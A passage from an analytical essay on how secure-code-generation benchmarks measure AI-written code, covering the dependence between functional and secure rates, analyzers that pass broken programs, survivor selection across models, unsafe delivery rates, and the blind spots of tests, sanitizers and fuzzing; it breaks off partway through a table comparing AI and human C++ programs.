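One reason the dependence is so much weaker than on CWEval may be the kind of mistake that makes a program fail. Patir and colleagues examined 15 functional failures and found that 14 had nothing to do with the underlying computation. For example, programs returned their output in the wrong form or raised the wrong type of error. The prompt describes the task in plain words without specifying the exact format, so a program can use the wrong format and still block an attack.

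Security is also judged differently, by a small language model that reads the code and a record of what the program did under attack, then decides whether the attack succeeded. A broken program can therefore pass the security check. Random errors by the judge would also weaken the measured dependence. If they reversed 10 percent of the verdicts on function and 10 percent of those on security, the covariance would fall to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of its true value. Errors of this size could explain only a small part of the contrast with CWEval.

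With one program per task, these data cannot separate differences between tasks from dependence within them.

### Security tools that pass broken code

Many studies measure security with static analyzers such as CodeQL, which examine code without running it. A program that does nothing contains no vulnerability for these tools to flag.

*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods for producing safer code. SVEN steers a model with a learned prefix, SafeCoder trains the model on secure examples, and PromSec repeatedly rewrites the prompt until an analyzer finds nothing wrong. The researchers requested 670 Python programs from each method and checked them with the static analyzers CodeQL and Bandit, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as a judge, and with unit tests that cover both function and security.

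The headline result is that 98.5 percent of PromSec's programs are secure according to CodeQL, but only 15.5 percent are secure and functional. For SafeCoder the reported fall is from 54.6 to 10.2 percent. (The 54.6 is Bandit's figure, although the text attributes it to CodeQL, whose figure in the results is 64.8.)

Part of each drop comes from requiring that the code runs, and part from stricter security checks. The published figures give a range for the first part. 40.0 percent of PromSec's programs run correctly, and CodeQL flags 1.5 percent of all its programs, so between 38.5 and 40.0 percent must run correctly and have no CodeQL alert. The same reasoning gives wider ranges for the other two methods, which sometimes returned no code.

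| Method | Returned code | No CodeQL alert | No CodeQL alert and runs | Passes unit tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromSec | 100 | 98.5 | 38.5 to 40.0 | 13.3 |
| SVEN | 79.4 | 66.3 | 20.3 to 33.4 | 5.8 |
| SafeCoder | 73.4 | 64.8 | 27.8 to 36.4 | 3.0 |

Requiring that the code runs lowers PromSec's score by about 59 percentage points, and requiring that it also passes the unit tests lowers it by about 26 more. Code that does not run therefore accounts for roughly 70 percent of the fall. For SafeCoder, the share is between 46 and 60 percent.

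This split depends on the order of the checks, however. GPT-4o classifies only 20.6 percent of PromSec's programs as secure. If this security check came first, it would remove at least 78 points, and the requirement to run could then remove no more than about 21. Both explanations therefore apply to largely the same programs, so no single division of the fall between them is correct.

The reported joint rates of 15.5 and 10.2 percent also appear too high. Tessa and colleagues say that a program counts only if it passes all three analyzers and the unit tests, but just 13.3 and 3.0 percent of programs pass the unit tests, and the joint rates cannot be higher than that. The figures for SVEN and SafeCoder almost exactly match GPT-4o's verdicts, so the published rates may leave out the unit tests.

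Tessa and colleagues conclude that analyzers label non-functional code secure disproportionately often. In one of their examples, PromSec's function treats a web request as the wrong type of object and crashes at once, yet both analyzers and GPT-4o pass it. But the totals do not establish that broken code passes more often than working code. CodeQL passes at least 97.5 percent of PromSec's broken programs and at least 96 percent of those that run. Because it passes nearly all programs in both groups, the covariance must be close to zero, between −0.9 and +0.6 points.

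The measured dependence between working code and secure code can change sign depending on how the security check treats broken programs. Of Gemma 4's programs on CWEval, 49.9 percent are functional and secure, 21.0 percent are functional and insecure, and 29.1 percent are broken. If the check failed every broken program, the secure rate would be 49.9 percent, and the joint rate would be 14.5 points above the product of the functional and secure rates. If it passed every broken program, the secure rate would be 79.0 percent, and the joint rate would be 6.1 points below the product. The joint rate is 49.9 percent in both cases. The sign changes when the check passes 70 percent of the broken programs, the same as the share of functional programs that are secure.

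### Asking for security

Instructions to write secure code often make some programs safer and break others. Vero and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet no security reminder, a general reminder, or a list of the specific weaknesses to avoid in each application. They call the list unrealistic because a developer would rarely know all of these weaknesses in advance.

| Reminder | Functional | Joint | Secure among functional |
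|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6 | 32.9 | 61 |
| General | 45.5 | 34.5 | 76 |
| Specific weaknesses | 41.0 | 35.4 | 86 |

The conditional rate rises by 25 percentage points, but the joint rate rises by only 2.5. The specific reminder cuts functional but insecure programs from 20.7 to 5.6 percent of the total, but most of that reduction is matched by a drop in the number of programs that work.

*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports a similar pattern on 28 of the same applications. When the model received security requirements from a structured knowledge base, the number of functional programs fell from 26 to 21, while the number that were both functional and secure rose from 17 to 18. In two further runs with a coding agent, this joint count fell from 16 to 15 in one and from 18 to 16 in the other, even though the share of functional programs that were secure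 rose in both. Changes of one or two programs in 28 are well within chance, but they show that the conditional rate and the joint rate can move in opposite directions.

Security tests are a more precise form of instruction. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) showed models some of the functional and security tests before they wrote any code, then scored the programs on unseen tests. Across nine combinations of model and benchmark, the joint rate rose by an average of 19.3 percentage points, with seven increases and two decreases. The largest gain was for Qwen3 32B on nine CWEval tasks, from 22.2 to 73.3 percent. No comparison was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, which is unsurprising with 31 tasks in total.

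They also returned failed tests to the models and allowed up to two revisions. This is better evidence that the tests themselves help, because the comparison starts from the same programs. Among 465 programs, feedback that put security failures first turned 80 joint failures into joint successes and no joint successes into joint failures. Simply returning the full error logs turned 83 joint failures into successes and three joint successes into failures.

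On 11 tasks from CodeGuard+, with five programs per task, the published rates make it possible to count how many programs passed each combination of tests:

| Model and condition | Both | Functional only | Secure only | Neither | Product | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, task only | 49 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 82.6% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, tests shown first | 45 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 82.6% | 81.8% |
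| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, task only | 42 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 64.0% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, after feedback | 43 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 79.3% | 78.2% |

DeepSeek's joint rate is more than seven points lower with the tests than without them, but the product is the same. With the tests, the functional rate is one program lower and the secure rate is one program higher. The joint rate measures the overlap between functional and secure programs. It is at its upper Fréchet limit without the tests and at its lower limit with them, because with the tests no program fails both checks.

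Feedback had a similar effect on Qwen. Four more programs became functional and six more became secure, but the number that were both rose by only one. Multiplying the two pass rates would have given a gain of 15 points instead of two. Most of the programs that had failed both checks now failed only one.

These reversals may depend on very few tasks. Each task had five programs, so the five DeepSeek programs that were functional but insecure could all be attempts at the same task.

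### Training for security

Training can also shift the dependence. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) examined tasks that a model solved correctly before researchers applied a security method to it. When its code stopped working afterwards, the model had often left out the code related to the vulnerability or produced irrelevant text. Such output can only raise the share of broken programs that an analyzer marks as secure, which shifts the dependence in a negative direction.

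Training can also produce more code that both works and is secure. *SecPI* (2026) describes a method for training reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, to consider security unprompted. The method raised QwQ 32B's joint rate on CWEval from 54.1 to 60.7 percent, and a separate security ratio from 66.1 to 77.6 percent. On BaxBench the joint rate barely changed, from 18.1 to 18.4 percent. The researchers attribute the low scores there to the training examples, which were small self-contained problems rather than complete web applications.

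### Model generations and the mix of tasks

Santos de Moura and colleagues followed seven model families over three generations each, with 100 programs for every CWEval task and 380,800 programs in total. They measured the functionality-security gap, which is the functional rate minus the joint rate. For a single attempt, this is the share of all programs that work but are insecure. They also reported the conditional vulnerability rate, which is the share of functional programs that are insecure. The gap equals the functional rate multiplied by this conditional rate.

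Every family's newest flagship has a higher joint rate than its first, but none has closed the gap. Among the newest flagships, the gap ranges from 13 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's gap fell from 30 points with GPT-4o to about 10 with GPT-5, but GPT-5.6 Sol did not continue the improvement. DeepSeek's gap narrowed by 9.4 points over its three generations. The gaps for the other four families, which all have openly available weights, narrowed by between 3.7 and 5.6 points.

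Between Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the conditional vulnerability rate, which is the gap divided by the functional rate, fell from about 45 to 30 percent. The functional rate rose from 69 to 94 percent, which nearly cancelled the effect of that fall on the gap. The gap therefore narrowed by only 2.7 points, which is not statistically significant.

In 13 of 22 comparisons between a smaller model and the flagship in the same family, the gap did not differ significantly. In eight of the other nine, the smaller model had the wider gap. The study did not include Claude models, but Claude Sonnet 5.5's rates in the self-evaluation study imply a gap of 3.5 points on the same tasks.

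The study does not publish a secure rate that includes broken programs, so it cannot show whether the dependence has changed over time. It does show that security depends strongly on the task. Across all 32 models, 73 percent of functional Go programs that verify a digital signature are insecure, compared with 4 percent in Python. The Python library requires the programmer to name the permitted algorithm, while the insecure Go programs accept several. When the task is to load data from YAML files, 80 percent of functional Python programs are insecure because most reuse an unsafe loader that the prompt imports, compared with none in JavaScript.

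Newer models can also reintroduce weaknesses that earlier ones avoided. On a text search task, code written by earlier flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek searched for the user's text literally. Code from the newest ones treats that text as a search pattern, so an attacker can enter a pattern that takes an extremely long time to process.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) tests six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 450 tasks. Each model solves a different set of tasks, so the share of its functional programs that are secure partly depends on which tasks it solved. The benchmark therefore also compares security on the 271 tasks where all six models wrote functional code. On 52 scenarios used in both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's security result differs by 19 percentage points between writing a single function and working in a whole repository, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's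 stays almost constant.

The mix of tasks alone can make the dependence positive or negative. In a hypothetical benchmark, half the tasks are signature tasks in Go, where 27 percent of programs are secure, and half are the same tasks in Python, where 96 percent are secure. Within each language, broken programs are secure as often as functional ones. If a model's functional rate is 90 percent in Go and 60 percent in Python, the joint rate is 41 percent and the product is 46 percent, so the dependence is negative. If the functional rates are swapped, the product is still 46 percent but the joint rate is 51 percent, so the dependence is positive.

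## Safe code delivered, unsafe code delivered, and comparisons between models

A joint rate can be perfectly accurate and still hide the stage at which programs fail. Suppose model X has conditional rates of 0.50 for compilation, 0.90 for the tests and 1.00 for the sanitizer, and model Y has the same rates in reverse order. Both products are 0.45, but 100 requests to each model turn out very differently:

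| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Does not compile | 50 | 0 |
| Compiles, fails the tests | 5 | 10 |
| Works, sanitizer alert | 0 | 45 |
| Works, no alert | 45 | 45 |

A developer who keeps every program that passes the tests gets 45 good programs from either model. With Y, the developer also gets 45 programs that the sanitizer would flag, and can't tell from the test results which ones they are.

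The unsafe delivery rate is the number of functional but unsafe programs per request. With conditional rates q1, q2 and q3 for the three stages, it is

unsafe delivery rate = q1 × q2 × (1 − q3)

The rate of unsafe code delivered equals the functional rate minus the joint rate, a difference Santos de Moura and colleagues call the functionality-security gap. For a joint rate J, it can range from 0, when every failure comes before the last check, to 1 − J, when every failure comes at the last check. A joint rate of 0.45 could therefore mean up to 55 unsafe programs per 100 requests.

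Real models also differ in this way. In the tests by Vero and colleagues, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have similar joint rates (31 and 33 percent), but o1 delivers about 31 unsafe applications per 100 requests and Claude about 21.

Averaging the chained scores, as OSS-Bench does, makes the comparison worse because it gives credit for unsafe code. X's chained scores are 50, 45 and 45, which average 46.7. Y's are 100, 90 and 45, which average 78.3. Each of Y's 45 unsafe programs gets two thirds of a point for passing the first two stages, which adds 30 points to Y's average.

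The stages also differ in how they affect the unsafe delivery rate. In the earlier example of 1,000 programs, the conditional rates were 0.80 for compilation, 0.75 for tests and 0.833 for sanitizers, which gave a joint rate of 0.50 and an unsafe delivery rate of 0.10. Raising either the compilation rate to 0.96 or the sanitizer rate to 1.00 would increase the joint rate to 0.60. But the higher compilation rate would also increase the unsafe delivery rate to 0.12, because more unsafe programs would compile and pass the tests, while a perfect sanitizer rate would reduce it to zero.

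### Safe and dangerous failures

Engineers who design protection systems, such as emergency shutdowns for chemical plants, have long treated these two kinds of failure differently. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Typology of failure rates*, their main international standard, IEC 61508, classes a failure as dangerous if it could put the safety system in a dangerous state or make it unable to do its job, and as safe if it could not. For example, if a valve that should cut off the gas at high pressure closes for no reason, the failure is safe because the plant stops and loses money but nobody is hurt. Sticking open is a dangerous failure because the plant runs normally until the pressure rises, and then the valve can't cut off the gas.

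A compile error wastes the developer's time but leaves no program to ship. A failed test has the same effect if the developer discards the code. A memory error in a working program is more dangerous because the program appears normal, so the code ships.

Whether a failure is dangerous depends on the whole system, however. *Dangerous Failure*, an entry in the drilling industry glossary IADC Lexicon, quotes a technical report that defines the term in relation to a particular safety action and calls it irrelevant for "an individual item on the shelves". Similarly, a buffer overflow is dangerous if a developer ships whatever passes the tests, and much less so if the developer also runs a sanitizer.

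IEC 61508 therefore also separates failures that tests or operators detect from those they do not. If the user runs the sanitizer before shipping, on the same tests as the benchmark, it detects all 45 of Y's unsafe programs. Each model then delivers 45 programs, all without an alert, though the sanitizer may still miss some errors. For this user the joint rate is the right measure of output, and the models differ mainly in how much checking they need. Per 100 requests, X needs 50 test runs and 45 sanitizer runs, while Y needs 100 and 90. However, Y's unsafe programs already pass the tests, so they may be easier to repair than code that does not compile.

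Safety engineers also use a figure called the safe failure fraction, which *Glossary* (Iddir, 2019) defines as the proportion of a device's random hardware failures that are either safe, or dangerous but detected. Applied loosely to generated code, the fraction is 100 percent for X. For Y, it is 18 percent (10 out of 55) if the user does not run the sanitizer and 100 percent if the user does. It would be a poor way to rank models, because writing more broken code raises it. A model with 80 good, 10 broken and 10 unsafe programs has a safe failure fraction of 50 percent, while a model with 10 good, 80 broken and 10 unsafe programs has one of 89 percent.

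A compile error also prevents unsafe code only if the developer gives up on the model at that point. Many will simply ask again. Suppose half of a model's programs work and 20 percent of those are unsafe, and the developer accepts the first program that passes the tests. If the attempts are independent, the probability of ending up with an unsafe program is

(1 − 0.5^k) × 0.20

after at most k attempts. That is 0.10 for one attempt, 0.175 for three, and close to 0.20 for many. With enough attempts, the functional rate no longer matters and the risk per task is just the unsafe share of functional code, 1 − q3. Frequent compile errors then delay unsafe code but do little to prevent it.

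### Models that solve different tasks

The unsafe share of functional code leaves out failures that have nothing to do with safety, but it covers only the tasks that each model solved. A better model usually solves harder tasks, so a difference between two models' shares may reflect the tasks as well as how carefully the models write code.

Suppose two models each write one program per task for a benchmark of 100 tasks. Model A solves 40 easy tasks, 36 of them safely. Model B solves the same 40, 38 of them safely, and another 40 hard tasks, 24 of them safely. Neither model solves the remaining 20.

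| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe share on the 40 easy tasks | 36/40 = 90% | 38/40 = 95% |
| Safe share on the 40 hard tasks | none solved | 24/40 = 60% |
| Safe share of all functional programs | 36/40 = 90% | 62/80 = 77.5% |
| Safe programs delivered | 36 | 62 |
| Unsafe programs delivered | 4 | 18 |

A has the higher safety score, 90 percent against 77.5 percent for B, although B's safe share is 5 points higher than A's on the 40 easy tasks that both models solved. Including the hard tasks lowers B's score by 17.5 points. A benchmark that ranked models by this score would penalise B for attempting tasks that A cannot do.

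A still has some advantage, since it delivers 4 unsafe programs and B delivers 18. Sixteen of B's 18 come from the hard tasks, for which A delivers no programs.

### Truncation by death

Medical statisticians call this problem truncation by death. If a trial measures quality of life two years after treatment, patients who die before then have no quality of life to measure. The treatment may affect who survives, so treated and untreated survivors may be different kinds of people, even in a randomized trial.

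Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, shows how misleading the comparison can be with an invented population:

| Patients who | Share | Quality of life if treated | Quality of life if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| survive either way | 20% | 900 | 700 |
| survive only if treated | 40% | 600 | undefined |
| survive only if untreated | 20% | undefined | 800 |
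| die either way | 20% | undefined | undefined |

The survivors have these averages:

treated: (20 × 900 + 40 × 600)/60 = 700

untreated: (20 × 700 + 20 × 800)/40 = 750

The treatment raises quality of life by 200 points for patients who would survive with or without it, the only group in which both values exist. Dropping the dead and comparing the remaining patients makes the treatment seem to lower quality of life by 50 points. Rubin calls this method "simply wrong in general".

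The alternative is to group patients by what would happen to them under each treatment, rather than by what happened under the one they received. Frangakis and Rubin named this approach principal stratification in 2002, and the four groups in the table are the principal strata. *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects with Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2016) traces the comparison among patients who would survive under either treatment to earlier work by James Robins, in 1986.

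In a code benchmark, tasks correspond to patients, models to treatments, and failing the tests to death. The 40 easy tasks "survive" with either model, the 40 hard ones only with model B, and the last 20 with neither.

The coding version of this problem is much easier to solve, because a benchmark gives every task to every model and the tester can see which tasks both models solved. In a medical trial, each patient receives only one treatment, so researchers need strong assumptions to identify the patients who would survive under either treatment (Gonçalves, Yamamoto and Suzuki, 2026, *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework*). In Rubin's example, the trial data alone show only that the effect lies between −200 and 200.

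Chance still affects which tasks enter the comparison. When each model writes one program per task and the results are independent, a task that A solves 90 percent of the time and B solves half of the time has a 45 percent chance of being included. With several programs per task, the tester can calculate each model's safe share on each shared task, then average those shares using the same task weights for both models.

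Evaluators of AI reasoning have met the same selection problem. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, studied tests of whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answer. They edited arithmetic problems and checked whether the model's answer changed as it should. Some evaluations score only the problems that the model originally answered correctly, and this shifts the result by

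covariance of compliance and correctness ÷ share answered correctly

where compliance means that the answer changed as it should. For the model GLM-5.3, the shift was 7.4 percentage points on 1,000 problems, and it was positive in all four of the model deployments they tested. The number of operations in a problem, a rough measure of difficulty, accounted for 43 percent of GLM-5.3's shift.

The same formula holds for code. In the example of 1,000 programs, 83.3 percent of functional programs ran without an alert, compared with 64 percent of all programs. The difference of 19.3 points equals the covariance, 0.116, divided by the functional rate, 0.60.

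Pan and Pan recommend scoring every problem whenever possible, whether the answer is right or wrong. This is good advice for reasoning but works less well for code, because stubs are scored as safe and the safety of discarded programs hardly matters.

### Comparing only shared tasks

*SolEval* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,125 functions in Solidity, the main language for programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain. Running such a program costs a fee, called gas, for each operation, so a function that does the same job with fewer operations is cheaper. The paper compares models on gas costs rather than safety, and only on problems that all of them have solved. If one model solves problems x and y and another solves y and z, only y counts.

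This removes the selection problem for gas costs, but the set of shared problems can become very small. The weakest model on SolEval, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, solves 5.9 percent of the problems even with ten attempts at each. A comparison of all the models at once can therefore include at most about 66 of the 1,125 problems, probably among the easiest. By contrast, *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, with six strong models, kept 271 of its 450 tasks.

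The ranking of two models can also change when a third joins the comparison, because the shared tasks change. Comparing models in pairs avoids this but can produce a circular ranking. When each pair shares a different group of tasks, model A can be safer than B, B safer than C, and C safer than A.

The gas figures published by Peng and colleagues do not support their claim that their weakest model writes the cheapest contracts, which would suggest a trade-off between correctness and cost. GPT-4o-mini has the lowest figure, −9,964, and CodeLlama 7B has the highest, +18,267. The weakest model's figure is −3,472, so its contracts are not the cheapest whether a lower or a higher figure means cheaper.

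The definition of the vulnerability rate does not restrict it to shared problems, or even to working code. The same weak model has the lowest rate, 10.6 percent, compared with 26.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3, the best at solving the problems. But only 6.4 percent of the weak model's first attempts compile and 2.1 percent pass the tests, compared with 53.4 and 21.7 percent for DeepSeek-V3. The weak model's low vulnerability rate is therefore hardly evidence that it writes safer contracts.

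Restricting the comparison to shared tasks also leaves out the tasks that only one model can complete. For A and B, it keeps the 40 easy tasks and discards the 24 safe and 16 unsafe programs that B delivers on the hard ones. The result shows which model writes safer code on the same tasks, but not how much unsafe code a user will receive.

Medical researchers have made the same objection to studying only patients who would survive either way. In *Conditional separable effects*, Stensrud, Robins and colleagues (2020) accept that the effect in this group is well defined but think it is often hard to justify as relevant to patients or policy makers. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* points out that the group may be small or may not exist. The group also tends to be healthier than the patients doctors have to treat.

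Zhao, Stensrud and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference for All*, propose a way to keep the fair comparison without discarding the rest of the data. They divide each patient's time into the period when the patient would be alive under both treatments and any extra period when the patient would be alive under only one. They compare the treatments over the shared period and describe quality of life in the extra period separately. The separate description matters because a drug might extend life only in a severely compromised state.

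The same division works well for A and B. On the shared tasks, 95 percent of B's programs are safe, compared with 90 percent of A's. On the extra tasks, 60 percent of B's programs are safe. This analysis only requires counting in a benchmark, whereas in a medical trial it requires assumptions about what would have happened to each patient under the other treatment.

### Vague prompts as a test case

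The same selection problem can arise when researchers compare prompts instead of models. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether vague requests lead to less secure code. The researchers wrote four prompts for each of 165 Python tasks, ranging from an expert engineer's full specification to a beginner's incomplete and partly contradictory request. None of the prompts mentioned security. Ten models wrote the code, and the researchers say they left programs that did not work out of the vulnerability rate so that it would measure only insecurity.

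In a separate analysis, they found that fewer programs work as the prompts become vaguer. If so, the exclusion would remove a larger share of the programs written from vague prompts than of those written from detailed ones. This could bias the results in either direction. The tasks left for vague prompts might be mostly easy ones, which are probably safer, so the results would understate the harm. Or they might be mostly tasks where careless code is good enough to count as working, so the results would overstate it.

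The published rates, given here for four of the eight categories of weakness, make it possible to check:

| Weakness | Most detailed prompt | Vaguest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | 13.59% | 49.84% |
| Handling of exceptional conditions | 23.12% | 58.59% |
| Protection mechanisms | 31.87% | 38.00% |
| Neutralization of input | 31.25% | 30.75% |

For access control, the rates at the four levels of detail are 13.59, 15.00, 27.81 and 49.84 percent. Rounded to two decimals, these match 87, 96, 178 and 319 programs out of 640. The category has 20 tasks, so that is 32 programs per task at every level. The rates in the other seven categories fit the same count. If the researchers had simply dropped the failures, the denominators would have varied with the prompts, and it would be extremely unlikely for all 32 rates to fit.

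Most likely, either the rates include programs that did not work, or the researchers replaced those programs with new attempts. (Their formula also defines the denominator as all generated code, which contradicts the exclusion.) In either case, each task has the same weight at every level, so hard tasks dropping out cannot explain the large rise for access control. That makes the main finding more convincing than it would be under the stated method.

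It is still unclear how much unsafe code reaches a user who writes a vague prompt. Suppose the unsafe share of working code rises from 14 to 50 percent, while the functional rate falls from 90 to 50 percent. The unsafe delivery rate then roughly doubles, from about 13 to 25 percent. But if the functional rate falls to 20 percent instead, the unsafe delivery rate drops to 10 percent, because so little of the code works.

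The study's comparisons between models are less well supported. Wang, Zhong and colleagues find that CodeQwen1.5-7B, a small model, writes more secure code than Claude Sonnet 4, and that larger open models tend to be less secure when prompts are vague. They caution that the link with size is a "conditional association", since the models also differ in design and training. Survivor selection could also explain the link. If the rates cover only working code, the small models may have solved easier tasks, as A did. If they cover all code, broken programs may have been counted as secure. Comparing the models on tasks that they all solved would show whether the small ones write safer code.

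### Which rate to use

The models in the two examples rank differently on the three main measures:

| Model | Joint rate | Unsafe share of accepted code | Unsafe programs per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 45% | 0% | 0 |
| Y | 45% | 50% | 45 |
| A | 36% | 10% | 4 |
| B | 62% | 22.5% | 18 |

The joint rate is the right measure for choosing a model when all three checks run before shipping. Its inverse is the average number of requests needed to get one program that passes all three. If the tasks are typical, that is 2.8 requests for A and 1.6 for B.

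The unsafe share of accepted code is more useful to a reviewer who must decide how closely to inspect a program that has passed its tests. One in ten of A's accepted programs is unsafe, and more than one in five of B's. This share is also the relevant risk for a developer who keeps asking until the tests pass. But it is a fair way to compare how safely the models write code only if both are judged on the same tasks.

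A security team needs the unsafe delivery rate to know how much unsafe code a model will add to the team's software. If nobody runs the sanitizer, 1,000 requests will add about 40 unsafe programs with model A and 180 with model B.

When the measures disagree, the choice of model depends on how much harm unsafe code does. If each safe program is worth 1, each broken program is worth 0, and each unsafe program that ships is a loss of L, then 100 requests are worth 36 − 4L with A and 62 − 18L with B, so B is better if L is below about 1.9. X is better than Y for any L above zero. Ranking models by the joint rate amounts to setting L to zero, which treats shipping a memory error as no worse than failing to compile.

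No benchmark can supply the value of L. Rubin similarly refuses to put a number on death in the quality-of-life example, because doing so mixes facts with value judgments. But whatever L is, a developer who could recognise the hard tasks in advance and used B only for the easy ones would get 38 safe programs and 2 unsafe ones, which is better than A on both counts. Using B for the hard tasks too would add 24 safe programs and 16 unsafe ones, which is worthwhile only if L is below 1.5.

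## What passing the tests and the sanitizer leaves undetected

In the example of models X and Y, every program without a sanitizer alert counted as good. But a sanitizer observes a program only while it runs. In *SoK*, a survey of such tools, Song, Lettner and colleagues (2018) describe the result as "valid for a single run only". In OSS-Bench the runs are mostly test runs, so the tests and the sanitizer usually both miss an error that no test triggers.

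### Test inputs as a common cause

Meta (2025) gives an example in its announcement of AutoPatchBench, a benchmark for repairing memory errors. A C function copies a string into an eight-character buffer without checking its length, then prints it. If every test supplies a short word, the function prints it correctly and stays inside the buffer, so it passes both the tests and the sanitizer check. The sanitizer would report an overflow only if a test supplied a string too long for the buffer.

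The choice of test inputs is therefore a common cause that links the last two stages, like a power cut that disables several parts of a machine, except that weak inputs make programs pass together. Suppose 100 programs compile, and 10 of them print the wrong text even for short inputs. With long inputs, another 10 print the wrong text, and 10 more print the right text but write outside their buffers. The other 70 have no faults. If the tests judge only the output, the rates are:

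| | Short inputs only | Short and long inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests | 90/100 = 0.90 | 80/100 = 0.80 |
| Of these, no sanitizer alert | 90/90 = 1.00 | 70/80 = 0.875 |
| Joint rate | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Adding inputs cannot raise the joint rate, because a program has to pass on all of them, but the sanitizer's conditional rate can rise or fall. If the 10 programs that overflow also printed the wrong text, the long inputs would remove them at the test stage, and the remaining 70 would trigger no alerts. A perfect sanitizer score can therefore come from very weak tests or very good ones.

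Some code never runs in the tests. Jiang and colleagues give 60 percent as an example of acceptable test coverage, which leaves 40 percent of the code untested. A model could put a memory error there and lose no points if the code compiled.

Even when an input runs the faulty code, it often does not trigger the fault. *The Impact of Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that puts real, previously fixed bugs back into open-source software such as PHP and SQLite. Code added with each bug records when an input reaches it and when an input meets the conditions for the fault to occur. The researchers ran three fuzzers, tools that try huge numbers of random or altered inputs, for 24 hours. The fuzzers reached 77 of the 127 bugs but triggered only 43. The code containing the other 34 ran without the fault occurring, and a coverage report would have marked that code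 as tested.

Functional tests have the same weakness. SWE-Bench Verified contains 500 real problems from Python projects and checks solutions with tests that the projects' developers wrote. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, added stronger tests and ran them on 11,041 solutions that had passed the original ones. The new tests rejected 2,184, or about 20 percent. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, which moved it to fifth place. In one task, the program had to convert a password to text before passing it on. The original test tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 solutions without the conversion passed.

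(A language model wrote the new tests, so some of the rejected solutions may be correct. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this by relaxing tests that rejected valid alternatives.)

### Errors that a sanitizer misses as they happen

A sanitizer can also fail to report an error that does occur. AddressSanitizer surrounds blocks of memory with red zones, strips that no correct program should touch, and reports any access to them. Song and colleagues explain that tools of this kind miss an access that jumps over the red zone and lands in another valid block.

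Sanitizers that place red zones around blocks of memory also miss overflows inside a single block. In one of the survey's examples, a record holds a seven-character name followed by a flag that marks the user as an administrator. Copying eight characters into the name overwrites the flag, which could give an ordinary user an administrator's powers. The sanitizer doesn't detect this overflow because there is no red zone between the two fields.

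Other errors need a different sanitizer. For instance, MemorySanitizer detects reads of memory that the program has not yet given a value. Sanitizers can also miss errors because of their own bugs. *UBfuzz* (2024) describes a method for finding these bugs by running sanitizers on programs known to contain undefined behaviour, and gives an example in GCC's version of AddressSanitizer. Such bugs are hard to notice in normal use because the only symptom is a missing alert.

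### Fuzzing the OSS-Bench edits

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that standard tests leave many memory bugs undiscovered, and they measured how many more a fuzzer would find. They took the edits of GPT-o1 and Qwen3-A3B, the best closed and open models in their view, along with the original PHP code. For each, they used the first 500 valid test iterations and ran FlowFusion, a fuzzer made for PHP, with 50,000 altered inputs per iteration. That makes 25 million inputs for each version of the software. After removing duplicates, they counted these bugs:

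| | Original PHP | GPT-o1 | Qwen3-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes from invalid memory access | 3 | 101 | 211 |
| Access outside a block | 37 | 64 | 164 |
| Use after free, double free | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Other undefined behaviour | 15 | 163 | 350 |
| Total | 56 | 336 | 736 |

At most 56 of the bugs in each edited version can predate the edits, so GPT-o1's edits introduced at least 280 and Qwen's at least 680. The scores from the test logs correspond to only about 15 alerts for GPT-o1 and 45 for Qwen.

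The fuzzer's total for GPT-o1 is 22 times the figure from the test logs, but this ratio does not show what share of errors the tests missed. The fuzzer's total includes bugs that PHP already had, whereas the original code has a perfect memory-safety score in the tests. Nearly half of GPT-o1's total is undefined behaviour such as integer overflow (a number too large for its type), which AddressSanitizer does not detect and the test score may not include. The table has no category for leaks.

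The number of unique bugs is also uncertain. Hazimeh and colleagues warn that crash counts often exaggerate the number of bugs and that methods for removing duplicates are imprecise. One bad edit to a widely used function could produce many entries.

The totals also don't show how much *functional* code is unsafe, because the fuzzed bundles still include edits that break the tests. The fuzzing experiment is strong evidence that many errors don't appear in the test logs, but it doesn't give a conditional rate for the last stage.

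Qwen has three times as many alerts as GPT-o1 in the test logs and 2.2 times as many in the fuzzing experiment. The scoring formula would have to change for the fuzzing alerts, however, because deducting 0.69 points per alert would give both models zero for memory safety and the original PHP code only 61.

### AI and human programs

*The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) makes a larger comparison, with separate results for each program. Its dataset, VulBench-CPP, contains 8,918 C++ programs for 851 competitive-programming tasks. Human competitors wrote some of the programs, and three models that are also in OSS-Bench wrote the rest: Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. The researchers ran the programs on the tasks' public tests with AddressSanitizer and a sanitizer for undefined behaviour.

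The share of programs with an alert depends heavily on the denominator. The last row follows from the others by subtraction.

| Denominator | AI programs with an alert | Human programs with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| All that compiled | 614/6,580 = 9.3% | 43/1,665 = 2.6% |
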